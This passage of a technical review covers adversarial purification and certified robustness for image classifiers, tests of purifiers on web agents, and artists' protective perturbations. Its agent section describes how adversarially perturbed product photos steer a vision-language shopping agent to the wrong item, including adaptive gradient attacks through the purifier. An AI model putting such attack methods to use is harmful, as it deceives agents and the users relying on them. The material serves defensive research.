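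Nguyen and colleagues also do not report a test with NADD's random draws fixed. NADD draws random values for the initial noise, for the offset u and during denoising, and more noise during denoising improved robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. Fixing the draws would show how much of that improvement depends on the attacker not knowing them. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction for future work.

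The best settings also depended on the attack. NADD stops its correction at t = 0.585 for ℓ∞ attacks and at 0.434 for ℓ2 attacks, so its two sets of CIFAR-10 results come from differently tuned purifiers. A defender would have to choose one stopping time before knowing which kind of perturbation the attacker will use.

NADD takes about 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-run purifier.

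### Faster and fine-tuned purifiers

Other designs use even fewer denoising steps. In the Gaussian model, applying the ideal denoiser once shrinks a perturbation as much as the full DDPM process, so fewer steps need not weaken the defence. Yuezhang and Wei mention a guided purifier that reportedly keeps its robustness with a single step. But a one-step purifier also fell to 0.0% accuracy under DiffBreak, whose perturbations have no per-pixel limit.

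*DBLP* (2025) introduces a purifier based on a latent consistency model, which is a diffusion model retrained to produce a clean image in very few steps. It works on a compressed code instead of pixels, takes 0.2 seconds per image, and is meant for real-time use. *DBLP* also claims the best robust accuracy on several datasets, but robust accuracy is harder to judge than speed because it depends on the strength of the attack. Using a compressed code also adds a risk, since the codec experiments show that an encoder and decoder can enlarge a perturbation.

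A shorter denoising process should at least make exact gradients easier to compute. When Räber and colleagues tested a nine-step version of Lee and Kim's purifier, they could attack only about 16 images per day on each high-end processor. They considered testing a faster one-step design, but its developers had not released the trained network.

Li and colleagues trained ADBM's diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images directly into clean ones, whereas DiffPure's learned from ordinary pictures. They report that ADBM was more robust than DiffPure under their adaptive attacks, and much more robust than adversarially trained classifiers against types of attack not used in training. The second result matters because Liao and colleagues' U-Net was also trained on attacked images but failed completely against new perturbations.

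The purifier in *Divide and Conquer* (2025) varies the noise across the image according to the classifier's attention to each region, aiming to remove the perturbation while preserving more of the picture's content. It also replaces a repeated resampling step with a single one to save time and memory. However, the classifier computes its attention on an image that may already contain a perturbation, so an attacker could try to influence where the noise goes. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar objection to purifiers that use a classifier's predictions to guide denoising.

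ME-Net hides some of an image's pixels and fills them in from the rest. It resembles a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, but it uses matrix estimation instead. Nguyen and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 94% on clean images and 15% on images attacked using BPDA with EOT.

### Comparing the designs

For each design, the table lists the strongest type of attack reported at the stated ℓ∞ budget. Some designs scored lower against larger perturbations, such as Hyperprior at 16/255, or against attacks with no ℓ∞ limit, such as the Carlini and Wagner attack on the U-Net trained on new attacks. The attacks on DiffPure and NADD use new random draws at test time.

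| Design | Effect on the perturbation | Clean accuracy | Strongest attack at the stated budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Unknown | 88.32% | PGD, CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 0.55% |
| U-Net trained on classifier features | Subtracts more than the attacker added and makes other changes | 76.2% | PGD, ImageNet, 4/255 | 0% |
| U-Net trained on new attacks | Unknown | 63.5% | PGD, 10 steps, CIFAR-10, probably 8/255 | 43.6% |
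| Hyperprior | Enlarges chosen perturbations | 78.73% | BPDA with a U-Net, ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | Unknown | 61.53% | PGD, 10 steps, ImageNet, 4/255 | 11.83% |
| CRDR, low realism | Concentrates changes along edges | 46.14% | PGD, 400 steps, ImageNet, 4/255 | 7.68% |
| CRDR, high realism | Changes edges and invented texture | 62.02% | PGD, 400 steps, ImageNet, 4/255 | 19.22% |
| DiffPure | Shrinks random perturbations to about a quarter | 90.07% | PGD with EOT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.83% |
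| NADD, CIFAR-10 | Unknown | 90.22% | PGD with EOT, 8/255 | 59.52% |
| NADD, ImageNet | Unknown | 76.23% | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 44.23% |

The CIFAR-10 rows cannot be compared with the ImageNet rows. The two CRDR rows are the closest match because they use the same codec, classifier and attack. DiffPure and NADD on CIFAR-10 are also reasonably comparable, but DiffPure's accuracy fell to 23.7% in a fixed-randomness test, and no such result is available for NADD.

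The U-Net trained on new attacks cannot be ranked against those two purifiers, because it was tested with only ten PGD steps and a different classifier. Comparing HiFiC with CRDR would similarly favor HiFiC, whose result comes from a ten-step attack, while CRDR's come from 400-step attacks. The plain autoencoder was tested with a larger attack budget than the other CIFAR-10 designs, and NADD's ImageNet result comes from a different attack than the codecs' results.

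## Guarantees that can be proved with a denoiser

Attack experiments give only an upper bound on robustness, because a later attack may find perturbations that earlier ones missed, as happened with DiffPure. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly and certifies up to that size. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the system's accuracy under the strongest known attack.

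Proving anything directly about a large neural network's decisions is difficult. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by classifying many noisy copies of an image and proving something about the majority vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the form of the proof that later work on denoisers uses.

### Certifying one image

Let f be any classifier and σ the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The procedure has four steps:

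1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to each of 100 copies of the image, classify them with f, and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify a new and much larger set of noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many f assigns to A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on pA, the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to A. The bound is correct with 99.9% confidence. One minus this bound serves as an upper bound on pB, the probability of the runner-up class.
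4. If the lower bound on pA is above one half, return class A and the certified radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is an ℓ2 distance:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In practice, the certified radius would be slightly smaller because the procedure has to estimate pA. If the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies as A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.89 and the radius is about 0.61.

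Researchers normally calculate certified accuracy on clean test images, whose correct labels they know. A user can also certify an image that may already contain a perturbation, but learns only that all images within R of it get the same label, which may be wrong.

### Why the vote holds

The noisy copies of a clean image x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x. An attacker who adds δ moves the centre to x + δ but leaves the cloud's shape unchanged, so the original and shifted clouds overlap. Since f assigns a share pA of the original cloud to class A, it must also assign some of the shifted cloud to A.

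Cohen and colleagues worked out the smallest share this could be. The worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, which puts its mistakes where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. Its share of votes for A on the attacked image is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the inverse of the function Φ⁻¹. With two classes, A wins as long as this share is above one half, which means that ‖δ‖ must be below σΦ⁻¹(pA). This equals R when pB = 1 − pA. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the vote for A from 90% to no less than 61%, and a perturbation of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

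Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because any longer perturbation would change the answer of some classifier with the same pA and pB. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise treats the certificate as a function of the class probability alone, which is why the method works with any classifier.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, it assumes that the defender draws the noise independently of the perturbation. An attacker who knew the draws in advance, as in a fixed-randomness test, could fit the perturbation to them and might change the outcome of the vote. Second, a perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to 50%, so that the system often abstains, though it rarely gives a wrong answer.

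### Where the denoiser enters

Smoothing works poorly with an ordinary classifier, because the classifier has never seen such noisy images and its votes scatter over many classes. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept the classifier C fixed and put a denoiser D in front of it, so that

f(x + noise) = C(D(x + noise))

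The theorem's guarantee comes from the noise and the vote. It holds for any f, so the proof stays the same when f includes a denoiser. A better denoiser makes the classifier's votes more consistent, which raises pA and enlarges the radius.

The proof therefore does not establish whether the denoiser removed the perturbation. Salman and colleagues write that their denoisers are meant to remove the Gaussian noise, not the adversarial perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing does not change its decisions and that the certified radius, calculated from the exact probabilities, equals the input's distance to the decision boundary. The certificate is correct in this case even though there is no denoiser and the perturbation remains at full size.

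Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet denoisers first to reproduce the clean image and then to preserve the classifier's label for it. The second stage is similar to how Liao and colleagues trained their U-Net, which failed completely against adaptive attacks. But Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy holds against any attack within the certified radius.

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. Certified accuracy reached 31% when the denoiser was trained on substitute classifiers, without access to the ResNet-50's gradients. The same method certified predictions from the commercial image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Retraining the ResNet-50 itself on noisy images still worked much better, giving a certified accuracy of 52%.

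### What the radius means in pixels

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 4/255, a common ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 length of

(4/255) · √150,528 ≈ 6.1

The certificate covers about a tenth of that length. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change about 1,670 values, or 1% of the image, by 4/255. To change every value equally, the attacker would have to keep each change below 0.42/255, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

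Certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5 are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies at a budget of 4/255. A purifier can have 70% certified accuracy at that radius and still have no guarantee for most of the perturbations within that budget.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced these denoisers with a publicly available diffusion model, which handles many noise levels (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022). For a given σ, they found the step t at which (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ equals σ², multiplied the noisy image by √ᾱₜ, and ran the network once to estimate the clean image. The model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 1.0. That is three times the noise in the earlier example with ᾱₜ = 0.9.

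On ImageNet, they combined the diffusion model with BEiT, a large classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images, without training either model. The table gives the combined system's accuracy on 1,000 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
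| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result from any method. At a radius of 3.0, an earlier method with a specially trained classifier still had the best result, 23.4%.

More noise allows larger perturbations to be certified but lowers clean accuracy, which is 6 points below the classifier's own at σ = 0.25 and 29 points below at σ = 1.0. The zeros in the table come from the sampling. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA stays below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, this limit rises only to about 3.8σ. To certify the length of 6.1 with 10,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.9, almost twice the largest value in the table.

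Because of the same limit, DiffPure's noise level cannot give a useful certificate at its usual test budget. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, an average PGD perturbation on CIFAR-10 is about 6.5 noise standard deviations long, and certifying that distance would take more than a hundred billion noisy copies, all given the same label.

Carlini and colleagues denoised in one step because they found that the full reverse process made classification less accurate. A single step returns a blurry but mostly faithful picture, as expected of a least-squares denoiser. The full process adds new noise at each step and fills in sharp details that may belong to another class. A sampler that adds no noise between steps avoided this problem. With σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the denoiser 35 times per image.

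Training a diffusion model on many noise levels also helps. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. When they tested both at σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 60.1% accurate on images denoised by the first and 72.3% on images denoised by the second.

### Later improvements

With heavy noise, even one denoising step can turn an image into one from another class. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images but left out those that no longer looked like their original class. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

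Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that makes the denoiser's error most harmful to the classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. After one denoising step, the denoised image's distance from the clean image is σ times the error in the network's estimate of the noise, so this distance tends to grow with σ.

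*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to choose σ separately for each image. Smoothing this network certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's certified radius, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up.

The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet. Each entry uses the best σ for that radius, except those for Sun and colleagues' method, which chooses σ itself.

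| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | not reported |

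Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a standard error of more than 4 points. Their comparison with Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning method is more convincing because they ran both methods themselves. The fine-tuning method scored 68% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 3.0, and the new training scored 6 or 7 points higher at each radius.

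They also found that a denoiser doesn't always help. On MNIST at a radius of 0.25, the best classifier trained without one had a certified accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 95.4% for their method. At a radius of 1.25, their method did better, with 92.0% compared with 88.3%.

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% on ImageNet over another method that varies σ. But in their tests, the ordinary method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than theirs at every radius up to 1.5, reaching 64.4% at radius 0.5. Choosing σ for each image mainly avoids the fixed method's drop to zero at larger radii.

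One of their CIFAR-10 results allows a rare comparison with attack experiments. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their certified accuracy is 8.8%. Attacks on other diffusion purifiers at this budget left 46% to 60% of images correctly classified. The systems differ, but the gap suggests how much of a purifier's apparent robustness remains unproved. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also says that smoothing can certify only against small attacks.

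### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, and denoising adds more computation. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and an additional vote, took up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies.

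Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but it abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

Several newer methods reduce the computation needed for certification. Lei and colleagues train one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. They report that it needs 85 times less computation on average than earlier diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, with certified accuracy 5.3% higher. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the classifier's output probabilities, which cuts computation nearly tenfold. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method 9 to 12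 times faster than the leading diffusion-based ones. On ImageNet, it beat every method compared except those using diffusion models.

Even with faster sampling, the certificate is still probabilistic. At the usual 99.9% confidence, up to one run in a thousand may return a radius that is too large. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes this as unacceptable for security-critical uses and instead limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes, which gives a deterministic guarantee without noise or a denoiser.

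## Tests on web agents and on protected images

Most of the experiments so far tested classifiers on photographs of a single object. A purifier for a web agent would instead process pages with many elements, small text, and pictures that the website has often resized and compressed. Anyone who supplies a picture to the site could add a perturbation to it.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed AgenticPure, a test for these conditions. Their agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes both pictures and text as input.

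### A shop page with one altered photograph

Each test page has a search box that names a product and five numbered cards, each with a photograph, a price and a rating. The agent has to choose the card that shows the named product. The attacker controls the photograph on one of the wrong cards and tries to make the agent choose that card.

The attacker may change each colour value by up to 64/255, which is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and a quarter of the full range. People can see a perturbation of this size, but two annotators identified perturbed products at least as accurately as clean ones.

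Websites often shrink and compress photographs, which can disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Lin and colleagues therefore optimised some perturbations to work under random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, much as EOT optimises over a purifier's random draws. These perturbations fooled the undefended agent on 37 of 60 pages, and on 31 after the photograph was halved in size, compressed and enlarged again. Low-frequency perturbations that were not optimised this way fooled the agent on 41 pages before the same processing and on 2 after it.

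The main purifier was a four-step version of *Divide and Conquer*, which adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. It processed the page in overlapping tiles, which preserved its resolution, and the agent combined its scores from four purified copies. Lin and colleagues compared the purifier with compressing the image as a JPEG, storing each colour value in fewer bits, and adding random noise. They chose settings for these three methods that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did.

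The table gives accuracy on 60 attacked pages, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first two accuracy columns are grey-box results. The full attack set contains five low-frequency and three hardened perturbations per page, and each defence is scored on the worst of them.

| Defence | Clean cost, 200 pages | Hardened perturbations | Full attack set | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
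| 3 bits per value | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 36.7% (25.0–48.3) | not tested |
| Added noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% (22.9–45.0) | 30.0% (19.2–40.8) | not tested |
| Added noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 85.0% (76.7–92.5) | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| Four-step purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 90.0% (82.5–96.7) | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
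| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 83.3% (73.3–91.7) | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |

Against hardened perturbations, the four-step purifier beat the best simple method with the same accuracy loss on clean images by 45.0 points (30.8–55.8). The purifier's measured accuracy was 2.5 points higher against the full attack set than against the hardened perturbations alone. This can't be a real effect, because the full set includes the hardened perturbations, and the difference probably comes from the purifier's random draws.

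The purifier also outperformed the simple methods on 273 new pages with different kinds of products. It kept 83.2% accuracy under the full attack set, while the simple methods kept at most 44.0%. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the purifier kept 78.3% accuracy against hardened perturbations, compared with at most 28.3% for the simple methods.

The gap was smaller when the website's processing came before the defence. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the purifier then kept 90.8% and the simple methods kept at most 68.3%. With the second model, the gap was 13.3 points (3.3–23.3). These figures are more relevant to a shop that compresses every upload, but they include many pages on which the processing had already defeated the attack. On the 31 pages where the attack still worked, the purifier kept 83.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B and the simple methods kept at most 45.2%.

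The test also favoured the purifier because the product photographs came from ImageNet, the dataset its diffusion model was trained on. A real shop's pictures could differ more from the training data, and purifying them might then reduce the agent's performance more when there is no attack. The agent made only one decision per page, so the results don't cover a whole shopping session.

### What an informed attacker achieves

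For the adaptive attack, Lin and colleagues computed gradients through every denoising step and optimised a new perturbation for each page. They tested a perturbation with no frequency limit, a low-frequency one and the original grey-box one, and took the worst result. The four-step purifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. JPEG's fell from 40.0% to 8.3%, so most of its grey-box accuracy had depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

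All the adaptive figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested whether the attack had converged by running it on 20 pages with 180 iterations instead of 60 and an added restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with a fixed noise level, and from 97.5% to 95.0% for the four-step purifier. The starting values are far above the 50.8% and 57.5% in the table, so the check may have covered only part of the attack or unusually easy pages. It doesn't establish that 57.5% is close to the true robust accuracy.

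The version with more noise outside the area of strongest attention kept 80.8% under the adaptive attack, while its clean performance fell by a further 2.3 points. The gain is large, but the added noise may also have made the attack's gradients less useful.

Simple defences can look strong when the attack isn't designed to overcome them. With JPEG compression or blur, accuracy on these shop pages stayed at or above 95.0% against an attack from earlier work on agents, which had a budget of 8/255. Hardened perturbations with the larger budget reduced accuracy under the same defences to between 28.3% and 31.7%.

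### Perturbations that look like content

Some purifiers estimate from the input how much noise to add. One of them, SSNI, produced an estimate only about 1% higher for photographs with low-frequency perturbations than for clean ones. The estimator handled the low-frequency changes as ordinary image content.

SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy (43.3–68.3) under the full attack set. A purifier with a fixed noise level and the same loss of accuracy on clean inputs kept 75.0% (63.3–85.0). The fixed-level purifier was also better by 17.9 points (12.8–23.4) on the 273 new pages.

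SSNI's estimates had some value, because a fixed noise level equal to their average kept only 33.3%. Its main problem was that it added too little noise for these large perturbations. Against perturbations of up to 8/255 on 126 photographs containing text, SSNI kept 84.7% and the four-step purifier kept 87.6%.

Estimating where to add noise didn't help either. The four-step purifier's accuracy was 84.2% without its attention map and 87.5% with it, a difference of 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2). The difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0) on the new pages and zero with the second model. The overall noise level mattered much more. With a fixed level, grey-box accuracy rose from 51.7% at 0.1 of the full noising schedule to 85.0% at 0.2 and 88.3% at 0.3. At 0.4 it fell to 81.7%, and purification lowered clean accuracy by 15.5 points.

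Much of a low-frequency perturbation can remain in the photograph after purification. Lin and colleagues report a median energy share in the photograph of 0.91 with the four-step purifier and 0.62 with a fixed level of 0.4. If these are shares of the original energy, the four-step purifier shrank the perturbation's length by only about 5%, yet the agent still chose correctly on most pages. The shares could instead be fractions of the energy that remained after purification, in which case they don't measure how much the perturbation shrank.

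### Small text and the cost of resizing

Many diffusion purifiers shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on. This does little harm to a photograph of one large object but can make small text unreadable. Lin and colleagues measured the harm with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

On 250 questions, the four-step purifier lowered accuracy by 35.7 points (29.5–42.0) when it resized the photographs and by 4.0 points (0.5–7.6) when it used tiles at the original resolution. On 1,000 other questions, the drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points, respectively.

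The small drop in score at the original resolution depended on a majority vote over 20 purified copies. With a single copy, the expected drop was 10.8 points. Each copy took 1.41 seconds on a high-end processor, so 20 copies take about 28 seconds if the processor makes them one after another. On shop pages, four copies at 1.05 seconds each take about 4 seconds.

Attacks are also most effective on the text that the agent has to read. Perturbations limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 photographs, while perturbations on non-text areas of the same size succeeded on 1 of 21. On unattacked photographs, purifying only the tiles with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image.

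None of these studies describes a deployed system that uses a learned purifier as a defence. According to Lin and colleagues, even published tests of defences for agents had covered JPEG compression, blur and added noise but no diffusion purifier. An operator could still use a purifier without disclosing it.

### Perturbations that protect images

Protective perturbations, by contrast, are already widely used. Artists add them to their pictures before posting online, to stop others from training a model to copy their style. Glaze and Mist make an image generator's encoder represent the picture as if it had a different style. Anti-DreamBooth instead increases the error of the generator's denoiser.

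With protected images, the person running the purifier has the advantage of moving second. Once someone has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't change the perturbation in that copy, but the downloader can wait for a better purifier. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, consider the artist's disadvantage inherent.

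They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they trained a generator on 18 protected pictures and produced images for ten prompts. Five people compared each image with one from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected work. If the raters preferred the image from protected work half the time, that would mean the protection had no measurable effect. A rate near zero would mean it worked almost perfectly.

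Noisy Upscaling, the most effective of four purification methods, gave a median rate above 40% for each tool. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. By contrast, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had found in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that an earlier purifier had only a limited effect on the work of artists who were not well known.

The purifier was responsible for only part of this. For Glaze, the rate was already 30% without purification, because Hönig and colleagues used a slightly different training program from the one in Glaze's original evaluation. Purification raised the median to 40%. Choosing the best of the four methods for each image raised the rates further, but that comparison favours purification because the generator trained on unprotected work had only one attempt.

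Protection also varied considerably between artists, and held up best for those whose style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected work. The judges were members of the public because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part.

Glaze's developers confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it also removes details of the original art, especially in faces and in textured or high-contrast pictures. This reconstruction error may destroy some of the style the generator is supposed to learn. They later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures than the developers' reimplementation. In the user study, ratings of image quality and of style were very similar, so the loss of detail was probably small on average, though it could be large for some artists.

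The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that it may give artists a false sense of security and lead them to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Glaze's developers compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They released version 2.1 with changes to resist the new method, but an update can't protect images that others have already downloaded. The developers say in their documentation that Glaze is not a permanent solution.

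### Purifiers that learn the protection

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained an autoencoder to recognise the perturbations. It identified 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool meant to disrupt models that train on the pictures, with no false alarms on unprotected ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that the method removes the perturbations effectively and works against several tools, including Glaze.

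The 99.98% is a detection rate, so it doesn't measure how well a generator can learn from the cleaned pictures. Detection alone could help artists who object to training if companies discarded every picture they identified as protected.

LightShed learned from known examples, as did Liao and colleagues' U-Net, which failed against newly computed perturbations. But protective tools can't add new perturbations to pictures that others have already downloaded. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the narrow, structured range of perturbations that existing tools produce. More varied perturbations might be harder to recognise.

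Foerster and colleagues give access to their code only for research. TU Darmstadt, one of the universities involved, says in its statement *Light in the darkness* that the aim is to help develop stronger protection. But removing protection may not require specialised training. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that a general-purpose image model outperformed an earlier removal method, INSIGHT, in accuracy and image quality.

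### Perturbations built to survive purification

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AntiPure, a protective tool designed to keep its effect when someone purifies a photograph of a face before training a generator on it.

Yang and colleagues considered it impractical to optimise the perturbation directly through the purifier and the generator's training together, because tracking gradients through only five denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte purifier took up to 25 gigabytes of memory. They also found that the purified outputs varied far more than the perturbed photographs differed from the clean ones. They therefore gave up on carrying a precise perturbation through the purifier.

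AntiPure instead tries to maximise the change that the purifier D makes to the protected photograph:

‖D(x+δ) − (x+δ)‖

AntiPure can work even if purification removes the original perturbation, as long as the purifier introduces faults of its own, which the generator then learns and amplifies. It concentrates on high frequencies because purification at low noise levels changes fine texture but leaves the main shapes in place. It also makes the purifier's noise estimates at different noise levels more alike, so the purifier removes the wrong noise at each step.

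Yang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of faces of 50 people each. The budget was 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to the usual 8/255. The table shows the results for one collection, CelebA-HQ, after purification and training. Identity match compares the generated face with the real person, and a lower value means better protection. Higher FID and BRISQUE values mean less realistic or lower-quality images.

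| Protection | FID | Identity match | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no purification | 37.43 | 0.694 | 15.86 |
| AdvDM | 77.51 | 0.656 | 31.33 |
| Mist | 70.23 | 0.669 | 37.00 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 78.84 | 0.642 | 31.76 |
| SimAC | 67.37 | 0.673 | 33.73 |
| AntiPure | 81.15 | 0.611 | 43.60 |

AntiPure had the best result on every measure, but it lowered the identity match by only about 12% from the unprotected value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hide the person's identity. They aim to cause visible faults that help people recognise the generated picture as fake.

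The main comparison also lacks unprotected photographs that went through the purifier, so reconstruction error may account for part of the difference from the first row. The differences between the protective methods are more informative, because the photographs protected by each method all went through the same purifier.

The ranking depended on how long purification lasted. The table compares AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth on the same collection, using a slightly different purification schedule.

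| Purification iterations | Anti-DreamBooth: FID | Anti-DreamBooth: identity match | AntiPure: FID | AntiPure: identity match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124.62 | 0.602 | 54.45 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 84.83 | 0.635 | 59.97 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 81.22 | 0.647 | 68.84 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 77.30 | 0.639 | 78.21 | 0.599 |

Longer purification weakened Anti-DreamBooth but strengthened AntiPure, as expected, because AntiPure makes the purifier damage the picture. The owner has to choose a protection without knowing how much purification will follow. If whoever purifies the picture can choose the amount, the methods should be compared by their highest identity match, which is 0.647 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.636 for AntiPure. This gap is much smaller than the one after 40 iterations.

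Yang and colleagues describe AntiPure as a stress test for purifiers and a complement to existing protection. The method needs the purifier's weights, which an image's owner would rarely know in advance. Results were similar with a different version of the image generator, but that test did not include a different purifier. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, perturbations computed through one diffusion purifier often fooled a classifier behind another, so some of AntiPure's effect might transfer too. Yang and colleagues leave improving that transfer to future work.
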